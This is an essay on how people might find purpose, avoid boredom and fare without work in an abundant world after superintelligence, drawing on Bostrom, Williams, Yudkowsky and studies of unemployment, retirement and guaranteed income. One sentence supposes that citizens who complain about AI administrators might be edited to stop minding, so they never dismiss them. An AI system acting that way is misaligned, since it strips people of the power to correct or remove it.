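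Some climbers think a climb doesn't count without a real risk of death, but in a solved world a rescue machine could catch them whenever they fell. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and no such help is available. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in Bostrom's book, but he sees a problem with it. Suppose a climber falls into a crevasse and, as she lies dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. If somebody saves her, the danger was never real, but otherwise a society that could easily have rescued her lets her die for a rule she no longer accepts.

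Climbers could agree on a safe word beforehand, but that would remove much of the danger. A zone without a safe word would be more honest but harder to justify. Most countries already let people go where no rescuer can reach them, but nobody today is standing by with the means to save them. A compromise might be to let machines prevent death but not pain or failure, so that a fall would still mean a broken leg and a long crawl back to camp. Many climbers would presumably find that serious enough.

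Alexander takes the idea further, suggesting that people tired of bliss could live in a version of Amish country where they would go hungry if the corn didn't grow. Or they could enter a simulation, forget who they were and spend a century as Napoleon. They might also move between levels of utopia, and enjoy paradise more after a hard life in 18th-century France. But someone who forgets the outside world and believes he is Napoleon is in Nozick's machine again, with more struggle and less pleasure. His adventure would also be an atrocity if the starving peasants in it were conscious, and he would have no real company if they weren't.

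Disputes over such zones might also give people something to do. Alexander notes that many philosophers have considered politics the most human activity, and that Bostrom hardly mentions it. A community would have to decide whether to allow climbing without a safe word, and a machine couldn't settle that through intelligence alone, because the answer depends partly on how people want to live together.

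### Needing one person in particular

Golf might still seem fake to someone who wants to be needed. Bostrom's last defence is that other people's wishes can give us purposes we don't have to invent for ourselves. Suppose that Anna wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Anna to write the speech for his wedding. An AI could write a funnier one, but Anna can only do what Ben wants by writing it herself. The girl who wants her own father to read to her gives him a purpose in the same way.

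Bostrom adds that people could create such purposes deliberately, which Arena Magazine calls a "gift of purpose". In Alexander's version, a man pledges to be sad unless his friend climbs Everest, and has technology make him sad if he can't manage it naturally. He does this to give her a purpose, since she must now climb the mountain to save him from sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and Bostrom himself told Clearer Thinking that the bare two-person case was "a bit hokey".

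The pledge is flawed because the man's only reason to care about Everest is that his friend needs something to do. If she found out, she might feel like a child who loved helping her parents stir the cake until she was old enough to notice that they didn't need her. Ben, by contrast, wants Anna's speech for its own sake, and would want it even if she already had plenty to do. Natural wishes like his are common, but no one can produce them on demand. Supporting a World Cup team falls in between, since the contest is artificial but the fans' hopes are genuine.

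Traditions can also require people to do things themselves. If robots performed a community's rituals while everyone stayed at home, the tradition would arguably have ended. Alexander's example is fasting on Yom Kippur, which a robot can't do for anyone. But he doubts that religion would survive unchanged in a solved world. Vastly more intelligent people might discover which religion was true, if any, and going to church might then feel like filing a tax return. He also asks how someone could confess a sin if technology could remove the inclination to commit it. These are serious problems for a believer whose faith depends on mystery, but they matter less to someone who keeps the fast because her grandparents did, or who carries out her grandmother's last request.

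Bostrom expects people to notice more reasons of this kind once the urgent ones have gone. He thinks that the need to earn money, prevent pain and fight injustice now hides many "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape, much as daylight hides the stars. If those needs disappeared, he thinks it would be appropriate to give the quiet values more weight. The comparison holds only if these values really are there to be noticed. People with nothing urgent to do might also inflate trivial matters until they seemed important, as Saint-Simon did with headgear, and Bostrom offers no clear test for distinguishing such matters from real values.

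Social ties will also not be enough for everyone. A person who wants to transform the lives of strangers will not be content with giving a wedding speech. Alexander replies that most people today don't transform anyone's life either, and that they could live much as they do now while feeling far better. That seems right about most people, but it is little help to the others, or to someone without friends or family whose wishes could give her a purpose.

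The defence also depends on people continuing to want one another. Greenberg mentioned a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but who said this wasn't true of all her friends. Bostrom expects some people to find AI companions very compelling, and he wonders whether the usual disgust at this is sound or just a hang-up of people who grew up without them. Greenberg thinks it matters a great deal whether the companion is conscious. If it is, it might be a real friend with wishes of its own, and satisfying them could give a person a purpose. But a company that designed a companion to need its owner would have built Alexander's gimmick into a mind, which seems worse than a foolish pledge between friends.

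Alexander ends up less optimistic than Bostrom and wishes the book had included a story set in a deep utopia. He can imagine sports, communities and rituals there, but he isn't sure he could write about people whose lives readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. Writing such a story is a reasonable test of whether anyone has thought through the details. It may be too strict a test of whether the lives would be good, because novels usually need conflict and a good life can be dull to read about.

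### Chapman's village

All five defences try to supply something that people might miss. Perhaps people should instead stop looking for some of it. Bostrom mentions only in passing that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, but the Bayesian Investor review calls this a stronger argument than his main ones. The writer David Chapman has a similar idea. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (October 2026), he asks what people would find meaningful if superintelligence turned out surprisingly well. He says nobody knows whether a eucatastrophe, a sudden turn of events that averts disaster, will happen.

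Chapman thinks people often dismiss the meaning they already have because it isn't eternal or cosmic, then look for real meaning elsewhere, perhaps in another world or in the future. He considers this search self-defeating, since meaning is only ever "right here and right now". He sees hope as a way of avoiding the present, so he thinks it may even be good if superintelligence leaves people with nothing to hope for. They would still have what is in front of them, such as a conversation or a meal.

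This would remove much of the problem that worried Suits's Grasshopper. If building a house absorbs Striver, he has no reason to ask whether it is necessary. But Chapman is too hard on hope. A woman planting an apple tree can enjoy the digging, and part of her enjoyment is the thought of apples. Parents who hope that a sick child will recover aren't avoiding the present, because caring about a child includes caring about the child's future.

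Chapman is more persuasive when he says meanings change all the time. Public quarrels that seemed enormous a few years ago are mostly forgotten, and people have found new things to care about. He expects some meanings to vanish after a eucatastrophe and others to grow stronger, so life might become more meaningful overall. He also thinks, though he gives no figures, that work is meaningful only for a minority and that many of the rest enjoy the company but find the tasks tedious.

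He suggests for them a greatly improved version of village life, which he considers a natural way for humans to live. People would keep the company they used to find at work, without the tedious tasks. Most of Bostrom's defences would fit easily into such a village. It could have a choir, a football team, a harvest festival the villagers insist on organising themselves, and neighbours who notice when someone doesn't turn up. It would suit the aristocrat with his dog better than it would suit William Seeker.

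Chapman anticipates the objection that village life is constricted and repetitive. Past villages were constricting largely because people were too poor to leave or had nowhere to go. In a solved world, someone unhappy in one village could move to another the same day. The repetition would be harder to escape, since the next village would probably offer similar activities, such as singing in a choir.

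## Boredom, habituation and redesigned minds

A villager who changes choirs every ten years won't run out of choirs in a normal lifetime. But in a solved world, medicine might keep her healthy for centuries, and her life would have to stay good for all that time. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that no human life could stay good forever.

### A singer aged 342

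Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tested an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count she is 342 and has had the body of a 42-year-old for 300 years. She has become a famous singer and no longer cares about anything. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies.

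Williams thought this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. He called a desire categorical if it gives someone a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to see her children grow up or to finish a novel. A conditional desire, such as wanting water, matters to her only on the assumption that she is going to live. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out his argument in steps that come to roughly this:

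1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she has now.
2. After that, either she has no categorical desires and is intolerably bored, or she has acquired completely new ones.
3. If she is intolerably bored, she has no reason to go on living.
4. If her desires are completely new, her character has changed so much that she has no reason now to want that later life.
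5. So there is some point in the future beyond which she has no reason now to want to live.

The argument doesn't show when that point would come, so it is no reason to die at eighty. Elina could also stop taking the elixir whenever she liked. If people in a solved world had the same freedom, they would risk little by starting to extend their lives.

Step 4 may look odd, since most of us would rather become somebody different than die, but an example from Jeff McMahan makes it more plausible. A twenty-year-old has five years to live, and a treatment would give her about sixty more years that she can safely predict will be happy. But she would come to hate the sports she likes, lose touch with her closest friends and take up projects that seem bizarre to her now. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Hesitating seems right, but someone who hesitated and then took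 the treatment would still think the later life was worth something to her.

### Goose liver and Bach

The philosopher John Martin Fischer disputes step 1 in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), the Polish translation of a 1994 paper. He grants that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man who climbs Mount Whitney to prove that he has beaten his fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and never want to climb anything again. But Fischer argues that other pleasures are repeatable. He describes a gourmet named André who found a superb goose liver dish in a Swiss town, stayed three extra days and ordered it every evening. Fischer himself gets repeatable pleasure from Bach's second partita for solo violin. Lobster three times a day would soon become unpleasant, so an immortal would have to space out and mix her pleasures, as sensible people already do.

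Someone who heard the partita once a year would take a thousand years to hear it a thousand times. A violinist may well play it that often in an ordinary career and still love it at the end, so spacing out the hearings could plausibly keep the piece fresh for centuries. After a million years she would have heard it a million times, and nobody has experience of hearing a piece that often.

Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, thinks that after enough great paintings the next one would no longer be new in a way that mattered. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, suspect that this view treats a painting as a piece of information to collect. They point out that it would be bizarre for someone with many friends to announce that she had got all she could from friendship. They also quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years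 and still loved it.

Lamont's example of drinking water favors Williams, because the desire for water is Williams's standard case of a conditional desire. A drink can be as good the millionth time as the first without giving anyone a reason to go on living. The same may be true of lobster, but Fischer needs pleasures that are repeatable and also give people such a reason.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that the standard for such a reason is low. A passenger on a long flight with only a crossword and a few dull articles is bored, but she doesn't wish that the plane would explode. The essay borrows a thought experiment from Thomas Nagel, in which a healthy person chooses every Monday between another week of life and a painless death. Its author would always choose the week, and considers this equivalent to choosing to live forever. But a person can want each new week and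 still dread a life she could never leave, so the two choices aren't quite equivalent. A decent solved world would offer the weekly choice. The philosopher A. G. Gorman thinks that a few people might enjoy immortality but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The weekly choice somewhat weakens this argument, because a bet is much easier to accept if you can withdraw it at any time.

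Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add that many projects have no natural end. New viruses keep appearing for doctors to fight, and writers keep producing new novels. In a solved world, though, machines would deal with the viruses and probably with physics too, so people would have to rely more on novels, friends and lovers. The reply to Williams is therefore somewhat weaker for people in a utopia than for a lone immortal in today's world.

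Forgetting might help prevent boredom. Christopher Belshaw points out that being bored by *Hamlet* the twentieth time depends on remembering the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds an endless life kept fresh by forgetting "nauseating", because the person would make no lasting progress. That is a fair complaint for someone who wants to finish things, but people reread favourite novels because they have forgotten most of them, and no one thinks they are worse off for it.

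Another worry is that immortals would keep caring about things but never get round to them because, as the philosopher Todd May puts it, "There would always be time." Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that even people immune to ageing and disease would have accidents, and they cite an estimate that such people would live 5,775 years on average. Better rescue machines could raise that average a lot. But some things would still have deadlines, since a father who misses his daughter's first steps cannot see them later.

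That leaves the case where a person's character changes. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a life to a rope whose threads overlap, though none runs the whole length. Marya Schechtman replies that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar's objection to Williams is harder to answer. Young children have almost none of the desires they will have as adults, so by Williams's reasoning they would have no reason to grow up. Pereira and Timmerman write that one of them wanted to be a professional footballer as a child and would have been baffled to learn that he would become a philosopher, yet growing up was presumably still good for him.

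Fischer thinks what matters is how the change comes about. A woman who thrives in Manhattan can look forward to wanting a quiet flat somewhere warm when she is older, because she expects to reach that preference by reflecting on her own experience. She would feel differently if she expected someone to brainwash her into wanting it.

### Three ways for a life to go stale

The debate about Elina conflates several problems that a long life can have, some of which a solved world could fix more easily than others. Boredom is a restless feeling of being unable to engage with what one is doing. Habituation is the fading of a response with repeated exposure; someone who moves to a house with a sea view may stop noticing the view without being bored by it. Monotony is a lack of variety in the life itself, whether or not the person minds.

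| Problem | A listener's experience of the partita | What a change to her brain could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boredom | She wants it to end | Remove the restlessness |
| Habituation | She likes it, but it no longer gives her goosebumps | Keep the pleasure from fading |
| Monotony | She has heard it every evening for a century | Nothing, unless it leads her to do something else |

Boredom and monotony don't always occur together. A tourist in her tenth country in ten days may be bored by a very varied trip. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man called Peer lives as software and has his tastes rewritten from time to time. He is currently enthralled by carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Peer isn't bored and his pleasure hasn't faded, but most readers would say that his life has become monotonous. Bostrom uses Peer to show that people in a plastic world could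 stop feeling bored even if their lives were still boring.

*God Mode is Boring*, an essay on the website LessWrong, imagines a hundred thousand monks in the highest state of meditative bliss, to whom nothing ever happens. The essay argues that this world is lacking because there is no story to tell about it. The monks, who really are blissful, would presumably object. Hedonists and non-hedonists disagree about whether monotony is bad for someone in that state, and brain science won't settle the dispute.

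Even curable problems such as boredom can be useful. Elpidorou (2015), in *The Quiet Alarm*, compares boredom with pain and argues that people need both to live well. He describes Edward Gibson, a vaudeville performer of the 1920s who let audiences stick dozens of pins into him. Gibson felt no pain, and when he burned himself on a stove, he found out from the smell. Somebody who could not be bored might similarly spend forty years on a task that was doing her no good. But this only shows that people need a warning, which need not be unpleasant. Bostrom imagines an invisible layer of sensors on the skin that would pull a hand off a hot plate before its owner felt anything. A painless reminder to try something else might replace boredom in the same way, provided people heeded it.

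### The 162,330th cup of tea

If monotony does matter, a long-lived civilisation has to worry about running out of interesting things. Bostrom first asks why people value interestingness. One of his suggestions, quoted by steve.blog (2024), is that evolution gave us a taste for novelty because exploring taught our ancestors useful skills. If so, the taste would no longer serve its original purpose in a world where nobody needs skills. But the same is true of the taste for sugar or for sex, and few people want to give those up.

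Bostrom tells his audience that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to them as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Relative to what each already knows, a baby learns more in a month than a professor does in a decade. If interestingness depends on this proportion, it already declines by adulthood, and a very long life would soon have little of it. Bostrom expects the objective interestingness of civilisation as a whole to follow a similar course. It would peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade and then fall below the level of even the most stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries would already have been made.

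A post on steve.blog calls Bostrom's forecast "patently false" because new ideas are combinations of old ones, so each addition multiplies the possibilities. Twenty ideas can already form more than a million different combinations. But most of those combinations will be worthless. The calculation shows only that novelty is unlimited, and Bostrom doubts whether enough of it would be important. His forecast is also about discoveries that are new to everyone, whereas *Hamlet*, after four centuries, is still new to each person who reads it for the first time.

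Bostrom himself answers the gloomy forecast by arguing that not everything good has to be interesting. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he considers the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, and thinks it may be worth as much as one from a century earlier. The tea is one of Fischer's repeatable pleasures. It answers the problem of habituation, since the pleasure doesn't fade, but not the problem of monotony.

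On monotony, he compares a civilisation that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, whose fixed rules can keep producing patterns that nobody has seen before. Such a civilisation would stay the same at one level but be endlessly new at others. Most people tire of a real kaleidoscope within minutes, but chess and the string quartet also work within fixed rules and have occupied people for whole lifetimes. A lot therefore depends on how much interesting variety the rules allow.

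Bostrom also suggests that when people ran out of art, they could adjust their standards of interestingness and attend to ever finer differences. Closer attention can reveal real differences, as when a tea drinker learns to tell two oolongs apart, but someone who alters herself until two identical table legs seem fascinatingly different has discovered nothing.

### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, addressed these questions in *Fun Theory*, a series of blog posts he finished in early 2009. He asked whether a good future could stay fun for a very long time, and he thought Peer's passion for carving table legs was a poor answer.

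For Yudkowsky, an experience counts as novel only if it teaches something new. A person who has worked out a general method for Rubik's Cube learns nothing from the next scramble, even if no one has ever seen that arrangement before. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, yet a child can enjoy it for weeks, until she realises that a careful player never loses and further games have nothing new to teach her.

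Intelligence therefore makes the problem worse in one way, because a clever mind spots the general pattern and gets bored sooner. But it can also take up challenges that were once beyond it, as the child does when she moves on to chess. Yudkowsky proposed that people's minds should grow over the centuries, fast enough to keep opening up new kinds of challenge but slowly enough for people to absorb each change. He thought the supply of fun would grow faster than the minds using it.

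No one can prove that, but mathematics gives it some support, since any given set of methods leaves some truths out of reach. Growth of this sort also resembles childhood, which was a difficult case for Williams. But minds need hardware, and hardware has physical limits, so growth could only delay the end of novelty. The delay would be extremely long, though, and probably enough for someone worried about being bored at 300.

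Yudkowsky also thought that superintelligence should not solve people's problems for them. If it arranged each day to go as well as possible, its choices would determine how people's lives went, and their own choices would hardly matter. He preferred that it improve the ground rules, perhaps by making the worst disasters impossible, and then mostly leave people to run their own lives. They could still waste a year or build a bad boat, but the results would be their own doing.

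This is attractive for boats but not for diseases, which a superintelligence should cure even if doctors then have nothing to do. Somebody would have to decide which problems to leave for people, and the example of the climber in the crevasse shows how hard that could be in intermediate cases.

Yudkowsky argued in one post that a mind that never got bored might search for the single best experience available and repeat it until the stars went out. He considered that a terrible waste of a future, and concluded that boredom is one of the things we should want to pass on. This gives people a reason to keep boredom even if they could safely remove it.

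### Fitting the mind to the world

In a plastic world, people could cure dissatisfaction by changing their circumstances or themselves, and changing themselves might be easier. Contentment would then no longer be evidence that the world was good. Suppose that, with ordinary minds, 80% of people would be content in a good world and 20% in a bad one. A visitor who met a random inhabitant and found him content should quadruple her odds that she was in the good world. If everyone had been edited so that 99% would be content in either world, she would learn nothing about which one she was in. The inhabitants might still be living very well, but to find out she would have to look at what they did all day, or at what they had wanted before the edit.

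The philosopher David Pearce makes the best-known case for redesigning minds. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel, including wild animals. Habituation is central to his case. If people drift back towards a baseline mood after good and bad events, as some studies of lottery winners have been taken to show, then improving their circumstances will never make them much happier for long, and lasting gains require raising the baseline.

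Pearce wants "gradients" of bliss rather than uniform ecstasy, so that people would still respond to what happens to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's moods now range from −10 to +10 and would instead range from +70 to +100. A quarrel with her sister would take her down to 75, and she would still have a reason to make up. The visitor could learn something by comparing her good days with her bad ones, but nothing from how high both were. This change is much milder than Peer's, because her desires could stay as they were.

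It is hard to object to this on the ground that moods should be natural. Nobody chose their present baseline, and evolution shaped it for reproduction rather than happiness. Some people are born cheerful, and we don't call their cheerfulness fake. Anyone who thinks untreated depression is a misfortune already accepts that some baselines are worth changing. In 2019 doctors reported on Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who feels almost no pain or anxiety. She has had a career and a family, and appears to be much happier than most people. But like Gibson, she has sometimes found out only by the smell that she was burning.

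The objections are stronger when the edits reach desires. A widower who took a pill and woke up indifferent to his wife's death would feel better, but his feelings would no longer fit what had happened, and he would probably have been horrified at the prospect the night before. Fischer's remark about brainwashing also applies here. An overnight edit skips the experience and reflection that would have connected the old character with the new one, so it is a purer case of Williams's step 4 than anything that happened to Elina. Bostrom observes that mature neurotechnology could easily banish feelings of alienation, but that wouldn't answer the widower's worry, the night before, that he would become a stranger to himself.

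It also matters who decides how minds are changed. An edited person will normally endorse the edit, whatever it was, so her later approval proves very little. Parents would be choosing for children who can't yet consent, although parents already pass on their genes without asking. Those in charge would be the worst people to decide. If citizens complained about their AI administrators, it might be quicker to edit the citizens so they stopped minding than to fix the problem, and they would then never use their power to dismiss the administrators.

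These choices may be a long way off. According to steve.blog, rebuilding the human brain is much harder than building an AI of similar complexity. It criticizes Bostrom for spending most of the book on edits that will come too late to help with the arrival of superintelligence. If so, the first people to live in abundance will have ordinary brains, and will get bored and habituated as people do now.

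For those who do get the choice, one precaution would be to let edits expire. A woman could try a year without boredom, return to her old self with her memories intact, and then decide whether to renew. This would solve much of the consent problem, since she would no longer be under the edit's influence when she judged it. But the rule would be cruel to someone who had edited away a severe depression, because she would have to become depressed again every year before she could renew the edit.

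## What happens to people who no longer need to work

If the first people to live in abundance have ordinary brains, we already have some evidence about how they might cope. Researchers have followed people who lost their jobs, retired, won lotteries or received an unconditional monthly income in a trial.

A job usually gives a person money, a role that others recognise, and a way to be useful to somebody. A worker whose factory closes loses all three. A lottery winner gains money and can keep the other two, whereas someone in a post-instrumental world would have plenty of money but few ways to be useful. We can learn about that person from people alive today only if we know which of these things they gained or lost. Comparing people with and without jobs doesn't help much, because those without jobs are also poorer, and some lost their jobs because they were already ill or depressed.

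### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, depended on a single textile factory, which closed during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described what followed in *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933). People borrowed far fewer library books, even though they now had all day to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. Men stopped repeatedly as they walked down the main street, while women, who still had housework to do, mostly kept moving. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, regular activity, company, a shared purpose and social standing, as well as pay.

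The villagers were also very poor, and morale tended to be lower in families with less money. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, counting children as fractions of an adult, while the most apathetic families had 19. So we can't tell from the study how Marienthal would have fared if the factory had closed but the wages had continued.

Ninety years later, from October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first participants into similar pairs and had one member of each pair start four months before the other. Nobody who finished the preparatory training turned the job down. Those who had started work were better off financially and reported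 large gains in everything on Jahoda's list. Their physical health hardly changed, as the researchers had predicted, which makes it less likely that people were just giving positive answers to please the interviewer.

In the first cohort, which had only 62 people, participants who had not yet begun their jobs already reported higher wellbeing and status than similar unemployed people in other towns. Expecting a job seems to have helped them before they had done any useful work, although most of the benefits came once they started. The programme also raised incomes, so its results still don't separate the effects of work from those of money.

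### The same money, with and without work

One woman who had lost her job in Marienthal said she missed more than the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive." Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) quote her in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, which describes the best attempt so far to separate the effects of work from those of income. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. At the start, 78% met the survey's threshold for depression.

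The researchers divided the camp's blocks at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- A control group received 50 taka a week, about 60 cents, for answering a short survey.
- A cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey, probably enough to double what a refugee could consume.
- A work group received about 450 taka a week for a part-time job. Around three days a week, they walked round their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing.

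The work group's wellbeing rose by 0.21 on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and several other measures. The cash group's rose by 0.06, which could easily have been chance. The severity of depression in the work group fell by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), while a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya refugees had reduced depression by 0.15 SD. A standard deviation measures how widely people in a group differ, and an improvement of 0.2 SD would move somebody from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it.

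The refugees' choices also supported their answers. At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% would do it for nothing, and most of those still chose the unpaid work over a brief survey that paid 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of workers who gave up this money, ranging from 53% to 66%, but even 53% is striking among people so poor.

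Why the job helped them is less clear. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that company or routine explained the benefit. Workers who got a calendar of their working days did no better than those who didn't, and people who had been idle the most did not gain the most. The clearest change was in how much workers thought they were worth to their families. Nearly all of that advantage over cash came from men, whose community expects them to be breadwinners, and money without work may even have lowered men's opinion of themselves. Perhaps the job helped mainly because it let men do what others expected of them. But workers' wellbeing dropped by about 0.1 SD for each day since they had last worked, so just being called an employee doesn't seem to have been enough.

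The experiment is awkward to apply to a solved world because the researchers told the workers that charities needed better information about daily life in the camps, so the refugees had reason to think they were helping. In a solved world, anybody could still walk round the block with a tally sheet, but nobody could honestly give them that reason. People there would also have far more to do than the refugees, who had lost their homes, could not travel freely and spent hours each day sitting or napping. The experiment shows that a small job is much better than this, but not how it would compare with life in Chapman's village and its choir.

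### Retiring from unemployment

When an unemployed person retires, her days may stay much the same, but her neighbours no longer expect her to work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German survey data and found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but became substantially more satisfied when they retired. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a press summary that puts the gain at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what newlyweds gain.

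Hetschko and colleagues favour the explanation that society expects people of working age to have jobs but excuses the retired. In support, they report that the gain was larger for men, and larger still when outside circumstances forced people to retire. People who chose when to retire might have done so because their lives were already improving, so the second result makes it more likely that retirement itself caused the gain. Retiring also ends job applications and rejections. The press summary suggests that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy, which would fit Chapman's low opinion of hope.

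If much of the pain of unemployment is shame, Scripter's trucker would suffer more than his grandchildren, whose neighbours wouldn't have jobs either.

People who go straight from a job into retirement are a better test of how losing useful work affects people. Hetschko and colleagues followed Germans between 1984 and 2009 and found that people who retired this way were, on average, about as satisfied afterwards as before. In *Does retirement trigger depressive symptoms?* (2021), Anna Odone and colleagues pooled studies of more than half a million people and found that retirement was associated with a nearly one-fifth lower risk of depression. These averages can hide people who do badly, and those who dread retirement often put it off. Still, if losing paid work were a disaster in itself, these studies ought to have found that people were worse off after retiring.

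Retirement is therefore the most encouraging evidence about a post-work world, but it is weaker evidence about a post-instrumental one. A retired man may look after his grandchildren or nurse his wife, and nobody else is available to do it better. He can also look back on forty years of work, and he and his neighbours probably think he has earned his rest, whereas a child born into a solved world would have no such record.

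### Money for people who mostly kept working

Lotteries come close to isolating the effect of money, because chance decides who wins. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and got 3,362 responses. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, and they compared people who had the same chance of winning. Each $100,000 of winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD, or about 0.07 points out of 10. The gain showed no sign of fading, even after a decade. Effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and may have been zero.

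Taken at face value, the surveys imply that an unemployed German gained about as much satisfaction from retiring as a Swede would from winning $400,000. They differ too much for the exact figure to be reliable, but the comparison suggests how much a recognised role can matter. We can learn little from the lottery about life without work, because winners cut back their work only modestly. Most of the large prizes were between $100,000 and $800,000, which is seldom enough for a middle-aged person to stop working for good.

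Trials of a guaranteed income are closer to the policies that might support people after automation. Two large trials paid similar sums for three years but reached different results. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income Americans in Texas and Illinois, while *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) studied Germans who lived alone.

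| | American trial | German trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| People paid | 1,000 | 107 |
| Comparison group | 2,000, who got $50 a month | 1,580, who got small fees for surveys |
| Age at the start | 21 to 40 | 21 to 40 |
| Effect on work | 4.1 percentage points fewer in the labour market, and 1–2 fewer hours a week | No clear change |
| Effect on wellbeing | Better in the first year, then no different | Better throughout, and still better 18 months after payments ended |

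The American recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. This may disappoint people who expect those with more free time to learn new skills, but the recipients gained only an hour or two a week. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), the companion paper on health, reports that stress and psychological distress improved at first and then returned to where they would have been otherwise. This looks like the habituation that Pearce wants to engineer away. Averaged over the three years, any gain in mental health was smaller than 0.028 standard deviations.

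In Germany, by contrast, mental health improved by 0.31 SD and life satisfaction by 0.43 SD. The gain in satisfaction with income faded, but most of the others lasted. Recipients saved about a third of the money, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. They also reported a stronger sense of purpose, by 0.25 SD, but this estimate is less certain. Recipients happened to start with a slightly weaker sense of purpose than the comparison group, and without an adjustment for that difference the gain is smaller and only weakly significant. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether recipients had a job, but a small rise in the number taking courses.

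Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German money did more because each recipient controlled all of it, whereas the American payments went into households of about three people. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them, and the German trial paid far fewer people. A smaller American trial gives some support to the optimists, since it shows that the benefits of extra money don't always fade in the United States. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), a study of Black women in Georgia, reports less mental distress and better sleep among recipients after both one and two years.

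Kasy helped run both the German income trial and the Marienthal jobs programme. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), he and Lehner conclude that cash gives people security and control over their lives, while a job provides structure, contact and recognition, which cash alone doesn't reliably supply. They think these benefits of a job matter most for the long-term unemployed. Most participants in the German trial already had them because they kept working full time. They also knew that the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs.

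### Meaning in poor countries

Comparisons between countries seem to support a gloomier view of abundance. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, published in 2014 by the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, used a Gallup poll of 132 countries. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning.

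People in poor countries tend to be more religious, and in Oishi and Diener's data this accounted for part of the difference in meaning between poor and rich countries, even after allowing for education, birth rates and how individualistic each country was. The data favour this explanation over the idea that life gets its point from hardship, which a solved world would remove. Religion can give believers a reason to think their lives matter, and a congregation gives them things to do and people who expect to see them. If religion is the main reason for the difference, a rich society that stayed religious might keep its sense of meaning. But growing rich may itself make countries less religious, in which case abundance would still reduce meaning indirectly, and data from a single point in time can't show whether this happens.

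Dependence within families is another possible explanation, and it fits the purpose argument better. A mother in a country without pensions or childcare can easily name the people who need her. The wording of the question may matter too. It allowed only yes or no, and about nine in ten people worldwide said yes, so the differences between countries come from a fairly small minority. Some of them may have been more unsure about what "meaning" is than about their own lives.

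A difference between countries may not hold for a person whose income rises. The Germans who got €1,200 a month reported, if anything, more purpose than before. Most adults in rich countries have jobs, so the poll compares richer workers with poorer ones and provides very little evidence about people with nothing to do.

### Calhoun's mice

Writers who fear abundance often bring up a "mouse utopia". In 1968 the American researcher John Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a pen about two and a half metres square, with unlimited food and water, no predators and little disease. As he reported in *Death Squared* (1973), their numbers rose to 2,200 and then collapsed. Mothers neglected or attacked their young, and males fought or withdrew. Some, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", did nothing but eat, sleep and groom themselves. Eventually the mice stopped breeding and the colony died out.

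Plentiful food is a poor explanation for this, because the mice had it from the first day and flourished on it for most of a year. The number of mice in the pen, however, had changed. Wild mice that fail to win a territory can go elsewhere, but these had no way out. Some nest boxes stayed empty even at the peak, but the mice were short of defensible territory and of places in the social order. Calhoun himself blamed the lack of social roles for young adults. He had no matching pen with the same food and an exit, which would have been the obvious way to test whether abundance did any harm.

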